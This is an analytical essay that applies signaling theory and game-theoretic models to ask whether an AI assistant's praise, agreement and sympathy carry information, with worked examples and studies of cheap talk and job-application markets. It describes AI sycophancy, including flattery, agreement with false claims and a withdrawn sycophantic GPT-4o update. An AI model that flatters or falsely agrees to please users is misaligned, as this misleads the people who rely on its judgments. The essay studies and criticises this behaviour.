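# Can warmth and agreement from an AI be credible signals when they cost it nothing?

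## Praise, agreement and care as signals

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often praise a user's work, agree with their opinions and sympathize with their troubles. Economists, biologists and philosophers developed signaling theory to explain when one party can rely on what another conveys, and the theory pays close attention to what a message costs its sender. An assistant can produce kind words for anyone at no cost to itself, so the theory gives reason to doubt that a user can learn anything from them.

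Suppose a user shows an assistant a draft of a short story, and the assistant calls it vivid and well paced. Later in the conversation, the user says that a landlord must return a deposit within two weeks, and the assistant agrees. Then the user mentions that a close friend has stopped answering messages, and the assistant replies that this sounds painful.

Praise, agreement and care are three different acts. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) defines praise from an AI as a positive evaluation of a user's attributes, performances or products. "That is a brilliant insight" is therefore praise, while "I understand why you feel that way" is not, because it evaluates nothing. Agreement concerns a claim, and it can occur without praise, just as praise can occur without agreement. A model can call a user brilliant while rejecting their claim, or accept the claim without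 complimenting them.

Flattery and agreement can also be changed separately inside a model. For *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity on examples with and without a given behavior, took the difference between the two averages, and added that difference to the model's activity while it was writing. Increasing flattery this way barely changed agreement, and increasing false agreement barely changed flattery. Most of the test material was simple arithmetic and plain facts, though the separation also held in harder, unscripted conversations. A developer who stops an assistant from agreeing with false claims may therefore leave its flattery unchanged.

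Where the difference between praise and agreement does not matter, "approval" covers both. "Warmth" means a friendly, caring tone, including sympathy, and it can occur with or without approval. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) shows how researchers try to isolate it: their instructions for rewriting a model's answers call for caring language, reassurance and validation of feelings, while every factual detail stays as it was. (Models that learned from such rewrites still became more sycophantic, so the separation is easier to specify than to keep.)

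### What the words could reveal

The user might most obviously learn about merit, meaning whether the story is good or whether the landlord really has two weeks. Praise can only indicate merit relative to a standard. Vennemeyer and colleagues give the example of a five-year-old and an engineer who each solve a simple arithmetic problem. Strong praise suits the child but seems excessive for the engineer. An assistant that adjusts its praise to the person is therefore telling the user how the work compares with what someone like them would be expected to produce. A beginner who wants to know whether a magazine would take the story needs a different comparison, and may not realize that the praise rests on an easier standard.

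The words might also be evidence of the system's disposition toward the user, meaning a stable tendency to act for the user's benefit, with or without feeling. Among people, this is often the main thing a kind word conveys. A friend's sympathy is evidence of friendship partly because the friend could have changed the subject. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that human flatterers pursue their own ends within a relationship and adjust to the person in front of them, whereas an assistant's flattery comes from training data and design choices and appears across all topics and users. If so, the assistant's sympathy about the silent friend is weak evidence of its disposition toward this user in particular.

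"Care" can mean several things here. In Nautilus' *Your Chatbot Friend Is Only Pretending to Like You*, the psychologist Anat Perry says a chatbot can express an understanding of someone's perspective and a wish to relieve their pain, but cannot share the pain. A researcher in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* likewise wants to break down the claim that AI "provides empathy", since receiving signs of having been understood differs from receiving compassion. The user can partly test the understanding by checking whether the reply fits what happened with the friend, but has no comparable way to test the compassion.

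The assistant's words could also be evidence of the intentions of the company behind it. The company may have trained the assistant to give accurate feedback, to keep people coming back, or some mixture of the two. Approval that is useless as evidence about the story can still be good evidence about these intentions, because a company that trains for popularity is more likely to end up with an assistant that praises everybody. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after acknowledging that the model was sycophantic. Users could learn little about their own work from the flattery, but they could learn something about how the update had turned out. It was weaker evidence of what OpenAI had wanted, since a company can produce such a model by accident.

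### The terms

A signal is an act or message from which a receiver can learn something about a fact they cannot observe directly. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* that the signal would be unnecessary if the receiver could see the fact. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, which brought the idea into economics, also requires that the sender be able to alter the signal. An applicant can acquire more education but cannot change their age, so only education is a signal in Spence's sense. An AI assistant's approval is very easy to alter, since its developer can turn it up or down for millions of users at once.

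A costly signal is one that receivers believe because sending it falsely would cost the sender more than sending it truly. Cheap talk consists of messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked when they are sent. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) define the first condition more precisely as having no direct effect on anyone's payoffs. The praise for the story fits the definition of cheap talk well, but the agreement about the landlord fits it less well because the user can look up the law.

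Pooling occurs when every kind of sender sends the same message, so the receiver learns nothing from it. An assistant that calls every story vivid pools good drafts with bad ones. It can do this even when its internal processing distinguishes the cases. In the experiments on arithmetic and plain facts, the models' internal activity was nearly the same for agreement with true and false claims in the early stages of processing, then separated sharply in the middle stages. The user reads "yes, that's right" in both cases and can't tell from the reply which kind of agreement it is.

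Preference training is a stage in building an assistant. Human raters or users indicate which answers they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those. Usually the developer first trains a second model to predict these preferences as a numerical reward, then trains the assistant to produce answers that receive a high reward. Sycophancy is approval that an assistant gives because it pleases the user rather than because it is deserved.

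The "because" in that last definition refers to what training rewarded and implies no motive. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) follow the same convention in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, because researchers can rarely observe intent. They also found that researchers disagree about what counts as sycophancy. In their survey, 106 researchers rated 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise of the user averaged 1.74, but behaviors that favor the user as a person only through tone, deference or softened feedback averaged 0.14, close to neutral. On average, the researchers did not treat warmth alone as sycophancy, which is one more reason to judge it separately from approval.

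### A worked example

The remaining term, the likelihood ratio, is how often a sender sends a message when the fact is true, divided by how often it sends that message when the fact is false. If the ratio is 1, the message carries no information.

Suppose a user shows an assistant a story, and three in ten drafts from people like this user are good. Before reading the reply, the user should put the probability that the story is good at 0.3. In this invented example, the assistant praises 95% of good drafts and 90% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, it praises 285 of the 300 good ones and 630 of the 700 bad ones. Of the 915 drafts it praises, 285 are good, or 31%, so its praise should raise the user's estimate from 0.30 to only about 0.31.

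Assistant B praises 80% of the good drafts and 20% of the bad ones, or 240 good drafts and 140 bad ones. So 63% of the drafts it praises are good.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of good drafts it praises | 95% | 80% |
| Share of bad drafts it praises | 90% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio of praise | 1.06 | 4 |
| Probability that the draft is good, after praise | 0.31 | 0.63 |
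| Probability that the draft is good, after no praise | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The odds after the message equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The user starts with odds of 3 to 7. A likelihood ratio of 1.06 hardly changes them, while a ratio of 4 raises them to 12 to 7, a probability of 0.63.

B is the harsher reader. It withholds praise from one good draft in five, compared with one in twenty for A, but its praise is much stronger evidence that a draft is good. Even so, more than a third of the drafts B praises are bad, because bad drafts were so common to begin with. A is more informative when it withholds praise than when it gives it, since withholding lowers the probability that a draft is good from 0.30 to 0.18, but A withholds praise from only 85 drafts in 1,000.

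The user also does not know the rates. "Vivid and well paced" reads the same from either assistant. A user who thought A and B equally likely before receiving praise should then put the probability that the story is good at about 0.41. They should also become more suspicious of the source. A gives praise much more often than B, so a single compliment raises the probability of dealing with A from 0.5 to about 0.71.

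Praise is informative to the extent that it varies with the quality of the work, and kind wording adds no information. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, measures the information in a signal by how far the signal changes probabilities. Skyrms starts from a game devised by the philosopher David Lewis, in which a sender sees which of several states holds and sends one of several arbitrary signals to a receiver, who then acts. If both players swap the signals around in the same way, they do exactly as well as before. Similarly, an assistant that wrote "fine" about good drafts and "a nice try" about bad ones would be as informative as any critic to a user who knew the code. Calling every draft a "masterpiece" would give the user no information about quality. An assistant that praises every draft can still be informative if it keeps its strongest words for the best ones and the user has learned its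 scale.

The same arithmetic applies to agreement, with "true" in place of "good". To apply it to sympathy, we must first specify what the sympathy is supposed to be evidence of. A reply that responds to the right details has a high likelihood ratio as evidence that the system has followed the story about the friend. As evidence that the system is well disposed toward the user, the reply's likelihood ratio depends on how often a system without that disposition would write the same thing, and a suitably trained one could write it every time.

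### What "costs nothing" means

The assistant's words do cost something, because the company pays for the hardware and electricity used to produce them. But calling a bad story vivid costs as much as calling a good one vivid, so the cost can't help anyone tell the two apart. If each compliment used a dollar's worth of computing and assistant A kept praising at the same rates, its praise would be expensive, but its likelihood ratio would still be 1.06.

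Spence argued that unless education is less costly for more able job applicants, everyone will invest in it equally and employers will learn nothing from it. *Signaling Theory*, a review of management research by Connelly, Certo and colleagues, describes the best signals as very costly for low-quality senders and less so for high-quality ones. In both accounts, a signal is informative because its cost differs between senders.

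This distinction is a problem for one attempt to apply the theory to machines. *Appropriateness of Empathy in AI* (2026) ties the credibility of an assistant's empathy to the relative cost invested in the communication, and estimates that cost from three features of the text: emotional richness, perspective-taking and the use of details the user disclosed. These features make sense as stand-ins between people, because a long, specific letter of condolence takes an evening to write, and people don't do that for someone they care nothing about. But a language model needs only a little more computation to write a long letter than a short one, and it writes either one for any recipient. The details do show that the system processed what the user wrote, but that is evidence of comprehension, and it doesn't depend on how much computation the reply took.

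All of this concerns the cost of producing a message. Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, separates production costs, such as the peacock's burden of growing its tail, from costs that follow when others catch a sender in a falsehood. Some sparrows have plumage badges that advertise fighting ability, and other sparrows harass or exclude a bird whose badge proves misleading. A badge can therefore be credible even if it is easy to grow, as long as other birds punish false ones.

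Costs of this second kind could fall on a company. Spence deliberately modeled senders who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, whereas a company's assistant may talk to the same people every day. Undeserved approval could hurt the company's reputation and deserved approval could help it, so the two could differ in cost even though they take the same computation. That depends on somebody noticing. Du and colleagues observe that an assistant's flattery usually reaches one person in private, without the bystanders who might ridicule it in an office. Agreement, praise and sympathy also differ in how easily they can be shown to be false. A mistaken "yes" about the deposit may come to light when the landlord refuses to pay. Inflated praise for a story may never be clearly refuted, and it is hard to say what event would expose a false expression of sympathy.

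### Four views and what divides them

One view holds that approval is empty if it costs the sender the same whether or not the user deserves it, because an assistant built to please would give it anyway. A second holds that honest signals need no cost, since costless words can inform whenever the sender does better by being accurate. Számadó and colleagues support part of this view with a mathematical proof that honest signals can be stable at zero cost. A third holds that warmth has value without being a signal, so comfort about the silent friend can do the user good even if it is evidence of nothing. A fourth holds that credibility comes from the company, which, unlike the assistant, has money and a reputation to lose if the words prove false.

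Several of the disagreements among these views depend on facts. If the approval of present-day assistants already rises and falls with merit, the charge of emptiness is wrong as it stands, whatever the approval costs. If preference training pushes the two rates of praise closer together, toward those of assistant A, the shared interest that the second view relies on is weaker than it looks. It also matters how much users discount an assistant's statements because of their source. A user who already ignores its compliments loses little when they are hollow but also gains little when they are earned. Whether any design could separate the two rates, and let users see that it had, matters most for the fourth view. The third view raises the question of whether someone who takes comfort from an assistant's sympathy is relying on it as evidence of anything, which rates of praise cannot settle.

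## The view that approval without cost tells the user nothing

The argument that costless approval tells the user nothing begins with the developer's incentives. A developer who wants users to come back benefits when its assistant praises a story, and praising a bad story costs it no more than praising a good one. The user should therefore expect praise whether or not the story is good.

### Spence's model, with and without the costs

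Spence gave a numerical example of this reasoning. An employer faces two groups of applicants, a less able group whose members each produce work worth 1 and an abler group whose members each produce work worth 2. The employer can't tell them apart but can see how much education each applicant has. Reaching education level y costs a less able applicant y, counting effort as well as money, and an abler one only y/2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example.

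Suppose the employer believes that anyone with education of at least y* belongs to the abler group, and so pays 2 to applicants who reach that level and 1 to the rest. Only reaching y* raises an applicant's pay, so each applicant chooses either no education or exactly y*. A less able applicant chooses none if 1 is more than 2 − y*, that is, when y* is above 1. An abler applicant chooses y* if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, that is, when y* is below 2.

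If the required level of education is 1.5, a less able applicant would be left with 0.5 after paying for it, and does better by skipping it and earning 1. An abler applicant would be left with 1.25, and does better by studying. Only the abler applicants study, so the employer's belief is correct and the employer has no reason to revise it.

If education were free for everyone, workers in both groups would earn 2 for reaching y* and 1 otherwise, so all of them would reach it, however high it was. If the groups were equally large, the employer would discover that the average worker with the required education produces 1.5, and would cut the wage to match. The qualification would no longer distinguish the groups, an outcome called pooling that no choice of y* prevents.

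Charging both groups the same price doesn't prevent it either, because the price would have to be above 1 to keep the less able out and below 1 to keep the more able in.

Spence showed that sorting by cost can leave everyone worse off. In his example with equal groups, everyone would earn 1.5 if nobody could signal. Once signaling begins, the less able earn 1, and the abler are left with less than 1.5 because y* must be above 1. Someone who thinks costless approval is empty can accept this, because they claim only that costless words can't do the sorting.

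Spence's applicants know their own ability and decide whether to study. But the assistant, not the story, decides whether to give praise, so applying the model to an assistant means comparing what it or its developer loses by praising a bad story with what they lose by praising a good one. If the losses are equal, praise such as "vivid and well paced" is as uninformative as education would be if it were free. Whether they are equal depends on how developers train and sell assistants, which the model doesn't address.

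### Handicaps and unequal benefits

Biologists reached a similar idea by studying animal displays that seem wasteful. In 1975, Amotz Zahavi proposed that such displays are credible because they are a handicap, and an animal that can bear the waste shows it has strength to spare. One example is stotting, in which a gazelle leaps high into the air when predators are near. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, cite field observations that wild dogs were more likely to chase gazelles that stotted less, and that gazelles that stotted more intensively were more likely to escape when chased.

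Zahavi made the argument in words, and Alan Grafen modeled it mathematically in 1990. In Grafen's model, displays stay honest if the same display is a greater burden on a weaker animal than on a stronger one. Spence made the same assumption about education. Later theorists dispute that honest signals have to be wasteful.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo also describe a kind of sorting that Spence's example leaves out, in which two senders face the same cost but expect different benefits. Suppose a letter of condolence takes anyone an evening to write, and losing the evening costs 3. Someone who wants the friendship to last expects a benefit of 5 from the letter, while someone who is indifferent expects 1. Only the first person writes, so the letter is evidence of wanting the friendship. If the letter took ten seconds, both would send one.

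The letter is a better model for sympathy than education is, because a user who receives sympathy mostly wants to know the sender's motives, not the sender's ability. But the letter is a credible signal only if its cost is large enough to put off an indifferent sender, and an assistant's sympathy has no such cost.

### Perry's argument from scarcity

The psychologist Anat Perry made the fullest version of this argument about care in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023). She observed that people welcome an AI's empathy until they learn that an AI produced it. *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (Steigman, 2025) describes nine experiments that support this observation. Perry offered two explanations. First, someone who knows that a machine wrote the words can't feel that anyone shares their pain. Second, human empathy is demanding and finite, so receiving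 it shows a person that they matter to somebody, whereas an AI's empathy doesn't show this because it takes neither time nor emotional effort.

Perry's *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) develops the second explanation. Perry proposes that when one person empathizes with another, the recipient revises their expectations about how close the two are and how committed the other will be in future, and that low-effort, automated or outsourced empathy is less effective at changing these expectations. In a conference abstract, *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, Perry (2026) describes experiments that varied the effort of both the person telling a story and the person responding. Perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support.

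A user's close friend has stopped answering messages, and a colleague gives up a lunch hour to listen. The colleague could have spent the hour with somebody else, so the user has some reason to think that the colleague cares and would listen again next month. An assistant that says "this sounds painful" didn't have to turn anyone away to say it. It will probably be available next month too, but the user could have predicted that before it said anything kind, because its availability depends on whether the service keeps running.

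Perry's argument is about care, and it doesn't apply unchanged to praise or agreement. A user who wants to know whether a story is good doesn't need the critic to care about them. A tireless reader who cared about nobody could still tell good drafts from bad ones, and its praise would then be informative.

### Testing the reply to Perry

Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, argue that neither of Perry's explanations discredits artificial empathy. In response to the first, they say that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on what the recipient believes about it. For example, a parent's empathy is good for a child who doubts that it is genuine, and therapy can help people who distrust therapists. These examples are persuasive evidence that empathy can help, but they don't address whether the recipient can learn anything from it, because a child can benefit from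 a parent's patience without drawing any conclusion from it. That patience also takes effort from the parent, which makes it an odd model for empathy that takes no effort.

Tagesson and Stenseke add that attitudes toward AI can change. They cite an experiment in which researchers led participants to believe that an AI had a caring motive, a manipulative motive or no motive. Those told the motive was caring perceived the AI as more empathetic than the others did. This shows that people may come to accept an AI's empathy as genuine. But the groups differed in what the researchers had told them, so the result gives users no reason to trust the impression. A company could create the same impression by introducing its system as caring.

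They also concede part of the first explanation. They think it is reasonable to say that present systems do not feel anything, and they regard this kind of obstacle as a more legitimate reason to deny that AI has empathy than the attitudes of its users. This part of their reply therefore does not challenge Perry's claim that nobody is sharing the user's pain.

Tagesson and Stenseke answer the scarcity argument with a study in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and were more likely to hug a member of another group. The two argue that the people hugged would hardly think the hug less genuine after learning what the hugger believed. This is a plausible guess about the recipients. But someone who hugs every stranger may mean it each time, and a stranger who knows about the other hugs still won't infer that they are special to the hugger. The study does suggest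 that scarcity of feeling matters less than Perry implies, but even a person with unlimited sympathy has limited time and has to choose whom to give it to.

In their most interesting suggestion, they accept that choice is what counts. They say today's systems respond warmly to anyone, so recipients don't feel unique. A fairer test would be an algorithm personalized to one user, which treated that user as more important than anyone else and showed more empathy as the relationship deepened. Such a system would be selective in a sense, because it would favor its user. But the company could supply one to every customer, and each would have been just as devoted to whoever opened the account. The user would learn from its warmth only that they held the account and, if the warmth grew with the length of the relationship, how long they had used the product, both of which they already knew.

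Tagesson and Stenseke therefore argue convincingly against the "never" in Perry's title, if it means that people could never accept an AI's empathy as genuine. But they don't show that a user who accepted it would have better evidence than one who didn't.

### Can the wording itself be a cost?

An assistant's sympathy may tell the user nothing because it costs nothing. One response is to look for a cost in the wording, as *Appropriateness of Empathy in AI* does. It gives "I'm really sorry, that must feel overwhelming" as an example of a high-cost reply and "Ok, I understand" as a low-cost one. A person who gives the first reply invites a longer conversation that they may not have time for, whereas a language model only has to generate four more words.

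The proposal goes on to compare the reply with the message it answers. "Demand" is the amount of empathy that the user's message calls for, judged by its emotional language, its reasoning about feelings and its specific details. "Supply" is the amount in the chatbot's reply, judged in the same way. The score is then

Appropriateness = 10 − |Demand − α × Supply|

where α is a number below 1. It reduces the chatbot's supply because users rate chatbots as less empathetic than people even when the wording is comparable.

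Suppose the demand is 8 and α is 0.8. A reply with a supply of 8 scores 8.4, because the formula counts its empathy as only 6.4. A reply with a supply of 10 gets the full score of 10. So when users are distrustful, the formula rewards more emotional wording. This might restore some credibility if the extra emotion were hard for an insincere sender to produce, but any chatbot can add it with almost no effort. A developer who trained a system on this score would teach it to write the high-scoring reply to everybody, which is the pooling that a costly signal is supposed to prevent.

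The proposal is a short poster that reports no results. It describes a measure and a plan to apply it to an existing set of conversations that researchers had annotated for empathy. The measure might still help check whether a reply fits the message, since a user worried about their mother's surgery gets more from a reply that mentions the surgery than from one about "that situation".

### When writing became cheap

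Writing has often taken some people more effort than others, which helped readers tell them apart. AI has been removing that effort, so writing between people offers a way to observe what the theory predicts. An assistant's own words can't show this change because they never took such effort.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo use the term "mental proof" for an action that certifies something about the mind of the person performing it. Their main example is an apology. A good apology describes what happened and the harm it did, which is difficult for someone who hasn't understood them. Writing one also takes effort that someone who didn't value the relationship would probably not make. The apology is therefore evidence of both understanding and commitment. When a person can get the text from a chatbot in seconds, the recipient can no longer rely on it as evidence of either.

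The damage to a signal depends on whose costs fall. In Spence's example, if a new technology halved the cost of education for both groups, the employer would only need to raise the required level of education, and any level between 2 and 4 would still separate them. If the technology instead lowered the less able group's cost to match the more able group's, no level would separate them. Wojtowicz and DeDeo draw the same distinction for AI, which does the most harm where it reduces the high-cost sender's costs to those of the low-cost sender.

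Their two kinds of evidence also differ when the assistant speaks for itself, because the absence of cost removes the evidence of commitment but leaves the evidence of understanding largely intact. When a friend sends a perceptive message that a chatbot wrote, the perceptiveness may not be the friend's. When the chatbot replies to the user directly, the perceptiveness belongs to the system that wrote the reply, and the user can probe it with further questions, much as an examiner would.

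#### Thanks and apologies with an AI label

Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested how people judge a human sender who has had help from AI. Participants imagined planning a neighborhood fair with a friend called John and then read a message from him. Some also saw a note saying that AI had helped write parts of the message. ChatGPT had generated all the messages, so the labeled and unlabeled versions differed only in the note.

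In the first study, 119 participants rated how likely a warm person, and a cold person, would be to communicate as John did. The researchers divided the rating for the warm person by the sum of the two, so that 0.5 means the message does not distinguish warm people from cold ones. Without the label, an apology scored 0.75 and a message blaming the participant scored 0.39. With the label, both scored 0.50. If the ratings were true probabilities, 0.75 would correspond to a likelihood ratio of 3 and 0.50 to a ratio of 1. (The change for blame was not statistically significant.)

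In the second study, which added messages of thanks and boasting, 280 participants rated how warm John seemed on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Message from John | Warmth without label | Warmth with label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label made John seem less warm when he thanked or apologized, but not colder when he boasted or blamed. Participants apparently read less into the message because of the label, rather than holding it against him. When the researchers asked why John had used AI, the most common answer was that he needed help finding the words, and very few participants took it as a sign of bad character.

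The messages still had some effect. Without the label, the thankful John seemed 1.51 points warmer than the boastful one, and with it, 0.45 points warmer. The gap between apology and blame shrank by about the same proportion, 70%. These are large reductions, but under a strict version of the emptiness view the gaps would disappear. The study also measured what people believe such messages reveal in an imagined situation, which may differ from what they actually reveal. John was also a person whose feelings the messages could reveal, while an assistant writing on its own behalf may have no feelings to reveal.

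#### Job applications

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines real decisions in the market for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the platform added its own tool for writing proposals in April 2023.

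Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, and counted near-copies of a worker's other proposals as not tailored at all. They estimated effort from the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer usually wrote more tailored proposals and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers acted as if they saw tailoring as a sign of a better worker. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by $25.67. The average proposal took about a minute and a half, so even very little effort was enough to distinguish between workers.

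By 2024 the same difference in tailoring was worth $14.85. Among hired workers, tailoring no longer predicted a successful job, and proposals from the platform's tool scored higher when the worker had spent less time on them. Scores varied more than before, but employers could no longer learn anything about the worker from the differences. An assistant that praises every story could be uninformative in the same way, even if its language is fresh and specific each time.

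Galdin and Silbert fitted a Spence-style signaling model to the earlier data, then simulated a market in which proposals gave employers no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth in ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The real market had not reached that point, since employers in 2024 still gave some weight to tailoring.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, followed two categories of jobs on the same platform for about five months after the writing tool arrived. They found that the correlation between tailoring and an employer's decision to contact the worker fell by 52%. The correlation also fell for letters that workers wrote without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters those were. Experienced employers adjusted more than inexperienced ones. Employers also gave more weight to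 workers' past records on the platform, which are harder to fake but put newcomers at a disadvantage.

Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, whereas the simulation predicted slightly fewer hires and wages about 5% lower. The results are compatible, because Cui and colleagues studied five months of partial decline, a much milder change than the complete collapse in the simulation. But nobody has yet observed the shift from more able to less able workers that the simulation predicts.

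Both studies support the view's account of what happens when a cost that sorted people disappears. They give weaker support to its conclusion about assistants, because every freelancer wants the job and so has a reason to look able, whether or not they are. Galdin and Silbert limit their result to senders who want to persuade, and suggest that easier writing could improve communication when the sender wants to inform. An assistant's sympathy is similar to the freelancer's case, since a developer probably loses nothing by having it say "this sounds painful" to any user. Praise is similar too, if users return to whichever assistant flatters them most. Agreement is less similar, because a developer that sells correct answers has its own reason to avoid a false "yes" about the landlord's deadline, even though a false "yes" is as easy to produce as a true one.

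## The view that honest signals need no cost

The view that honest signals need no cost starts from cases like the false "yes" about the landlord's deadline, which can hurt the AI's developer once users act on it. Farrell and Rabin think it is a verbal mistake to ask why anyone would tell the truth when talk is cheap. Talk has no direct effect on anyone's payoffs, but listeners act on what they hear, and a speaker who cares how they act can lose by misleading them.

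### When a listener can believe cheap talk

Farrell and Rabin imagine an employer with two jobs to fill, one demanding and one undemanding, and an applicant, Sally, whose ability the employer can't observe. If Sally's ability is high, the demanding job is worth 2 to her, and the undemanding one is worth 0 because it would bore her. If her ability is low, the demanding job is worth 0 because it would be too stressful, and the undemanding one is worth 1. The employer also wants to match the job to her ability, so Sally has no reason to lie. The employer can just ask her, and she doesn't need an expensive degree to prove her ability.

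Now suppose the demanding job pays better and the employer can't easily monitor performance, so the job is worth 2 to Sally even if her ability is low. She will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the employer learns nothing from her claim. Speaking costs Sally nothing in either version, but she wants the employer to know her true ability only in the first. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true.

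Agreement, praise and sympathy don't pass this test equally well. A company that sells an assistant to lawyers doesn't want them to believe a false deadline, because they would rely on it and blame the product. Whether praise for a short story passes depends on what the user does next. If the user sends the story to a magazine, undeserved praise may lead to a rejection that counts against the assistant. If the user writes as a hobby and shows the story to nobody else, a company that wants return visits would like the user to think the story is good whether or not it is. Sympathy fails the test, since even a company that cared nothing for its users would want them to believe its assistant was on their side.

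Even a credible message can be ignored. Every game of this kind has an outcome, which game theorists call babbling, in which the listener ignores the speaker and the speaker, knowing this, says anything. Farrell and Rabin accept that babbling is logically consistent but consider it absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. Such people start from the usual meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. In *Noisy talk* (2007), Blume, Board and Kawamura describe a model in which a small share of speakers are always honest and a small share of listeners always credulous. Under one further technical restriction, babbling disappears and the remaining outcome is close to the most informative one. So a user who dismisses everything an assistant says because saying it costs nothing may be losing information.

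Signals that take no extra effort to send also inform people in real markets. In *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) studied millions of online negotiations. Typing $500 takes no more effort than typing $497, but items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8–12% lower and were 15–25% more likely to sell. Some sellers apparently use a round price to show that they will accept less for a quick sale. Patient sellers could use round prices too, but would then attract low offers they don't want. An assistant's praise carries no such penalty unless the developer loses something when a user overrates a bad story.

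### How much a biased speaker can convey

Sally's interests either match the employer's or give her reason to make the same claim every time. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models the cases in between. It shows that the speaker divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reports only which range contains the truth.

Suppose a story's merit, m, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The assistant observes m and says something, and the user then forms an estimate, e. The user wants e to be close to m and loses (e − m)². The assistant behaves as if the best estimate were m + b, where b is its pull toward pleasing the user, and loses (e − m − b)². If b = 0.1, the assistant would prefer users to rate every story one point too high on a ten-point scale. The model applies even if the assistant doesn't want this in a human sense, because b can describe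 whatever behavior its training rewarded.

Exact scores can't be credible in this setting. If the user took them at face value, the assistant would add b to each one. If the user responded by subtracting b, the assistant would add 2b, and so on. Farrell and Rabin explain why some information can still get through. If the user's estimate can take only a few values, the available exaggerations may all be too large to be worthwhile.

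Suppose the assistant has two messages, "needs work" for stories with merit below some cut c and "good" for the rest. A user who hears "needs work" should estimate the middle of the lower range, c/2. A user who hears "good" should estimate (1 + c)/2. At the cut itself, neither message can be better for the assistant than the other, so its preferred estimate must lie halfway between the two:

c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

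which gives c = 1/2 − 2b.

At b = 0.1 the cut is at 0.3, and the user estimates a story's merit at 0.15 after hearing "needs work" and 0.65 after hearing "good". For a story with merit 0.2, the assistant's preferred estimate is 0.3. "Needs work" misses this by 0.15 and "good" misses it by 0.35, so the assistant honestly says "needs work" despite its bias. For a story with merit 0.35, "good" comes closer to its preferred estimate of 0.45.

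An unbiased assistant with two messages would set the cutoff at 0.5. The bias lowers it to 0.3, so the assistant also praises stories between 0.3 and 0.5. It now calls 70% of stories "good", and a user who hears this learns only that the story's merit is above 0.3. A user who hears "needs work" learns that the merit is below 0.3, which is a much narrower range. At b = 0.25 the cutoff reaches 0, so the assistant calls every story good and the user learns nothing.

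More messages become possible as the bias b shrinks. Three messages are possible only if b is below 1/12, and n messages only if b is below 1/(2n(n − 1)). The last column of the table gives the reduction in the user's average squared error, compared with hearing nothing.

| Bias b | Most messages the user can tell apart | Cuts between them | Reduction in error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |
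| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.01 | 7 | six, from 0.02 to 0.74 | 96% |

An assistant with a noticeable bias can therefore still be quite useful if it speaks in broad categories and the user interprets them correctly. The bias also hurts the assistant. At b = 0.1, its average loss is about 0.041, but the loss would be 0.010 if the assistant always reported the exact merit and users believed it. A company would therefore gain if it could commit its assistant to honesty.

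The calculation assumes that the user knows b, but users of real assistants don't. Blume and colleagues describe a version by Morgan and Stocken in which the listener is unsure of the speaker's bias. Speakers who share the listener's aims can then reveal the exact value when it is low enough. A speaker with an upward bias has little reason to call a good story poor, so a user can more or less believe detailed criticism, but praise might have come from a flatterer.

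An adviser who shares almost all of a person's aims can still give distorted advice. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who shares the decision maker's preferences among several projects but ignores the value of choosing none of them. Under some conditions, the adviser favors projects that look better, even when a different one would be better for both. Suppose a user asks which of two stories to send to a magazine and might decide to send neither. An adviser who wants something submitted may recommend the more conventional story because the user is more likely to accept that advice. Asking the adviser to compare the stories instead of grading them doesn't remove this distortion.

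### Signals that are cheap when true

The speaker and listener in these models want at least partly similar things. Some biologists make a stronger claim, that signals can be both free and honest even when interests conflict. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) illustrates this with a deliberately extreme example. Every animal wants to seem as strong as possible. It can signal any strength up to its own for free, but exaggerating is fatal. Each animal therefore signals exactly its true strength. A biologist who measured the cost of these signals would find none, because only exaggerated signals are costly and no animal sends them.

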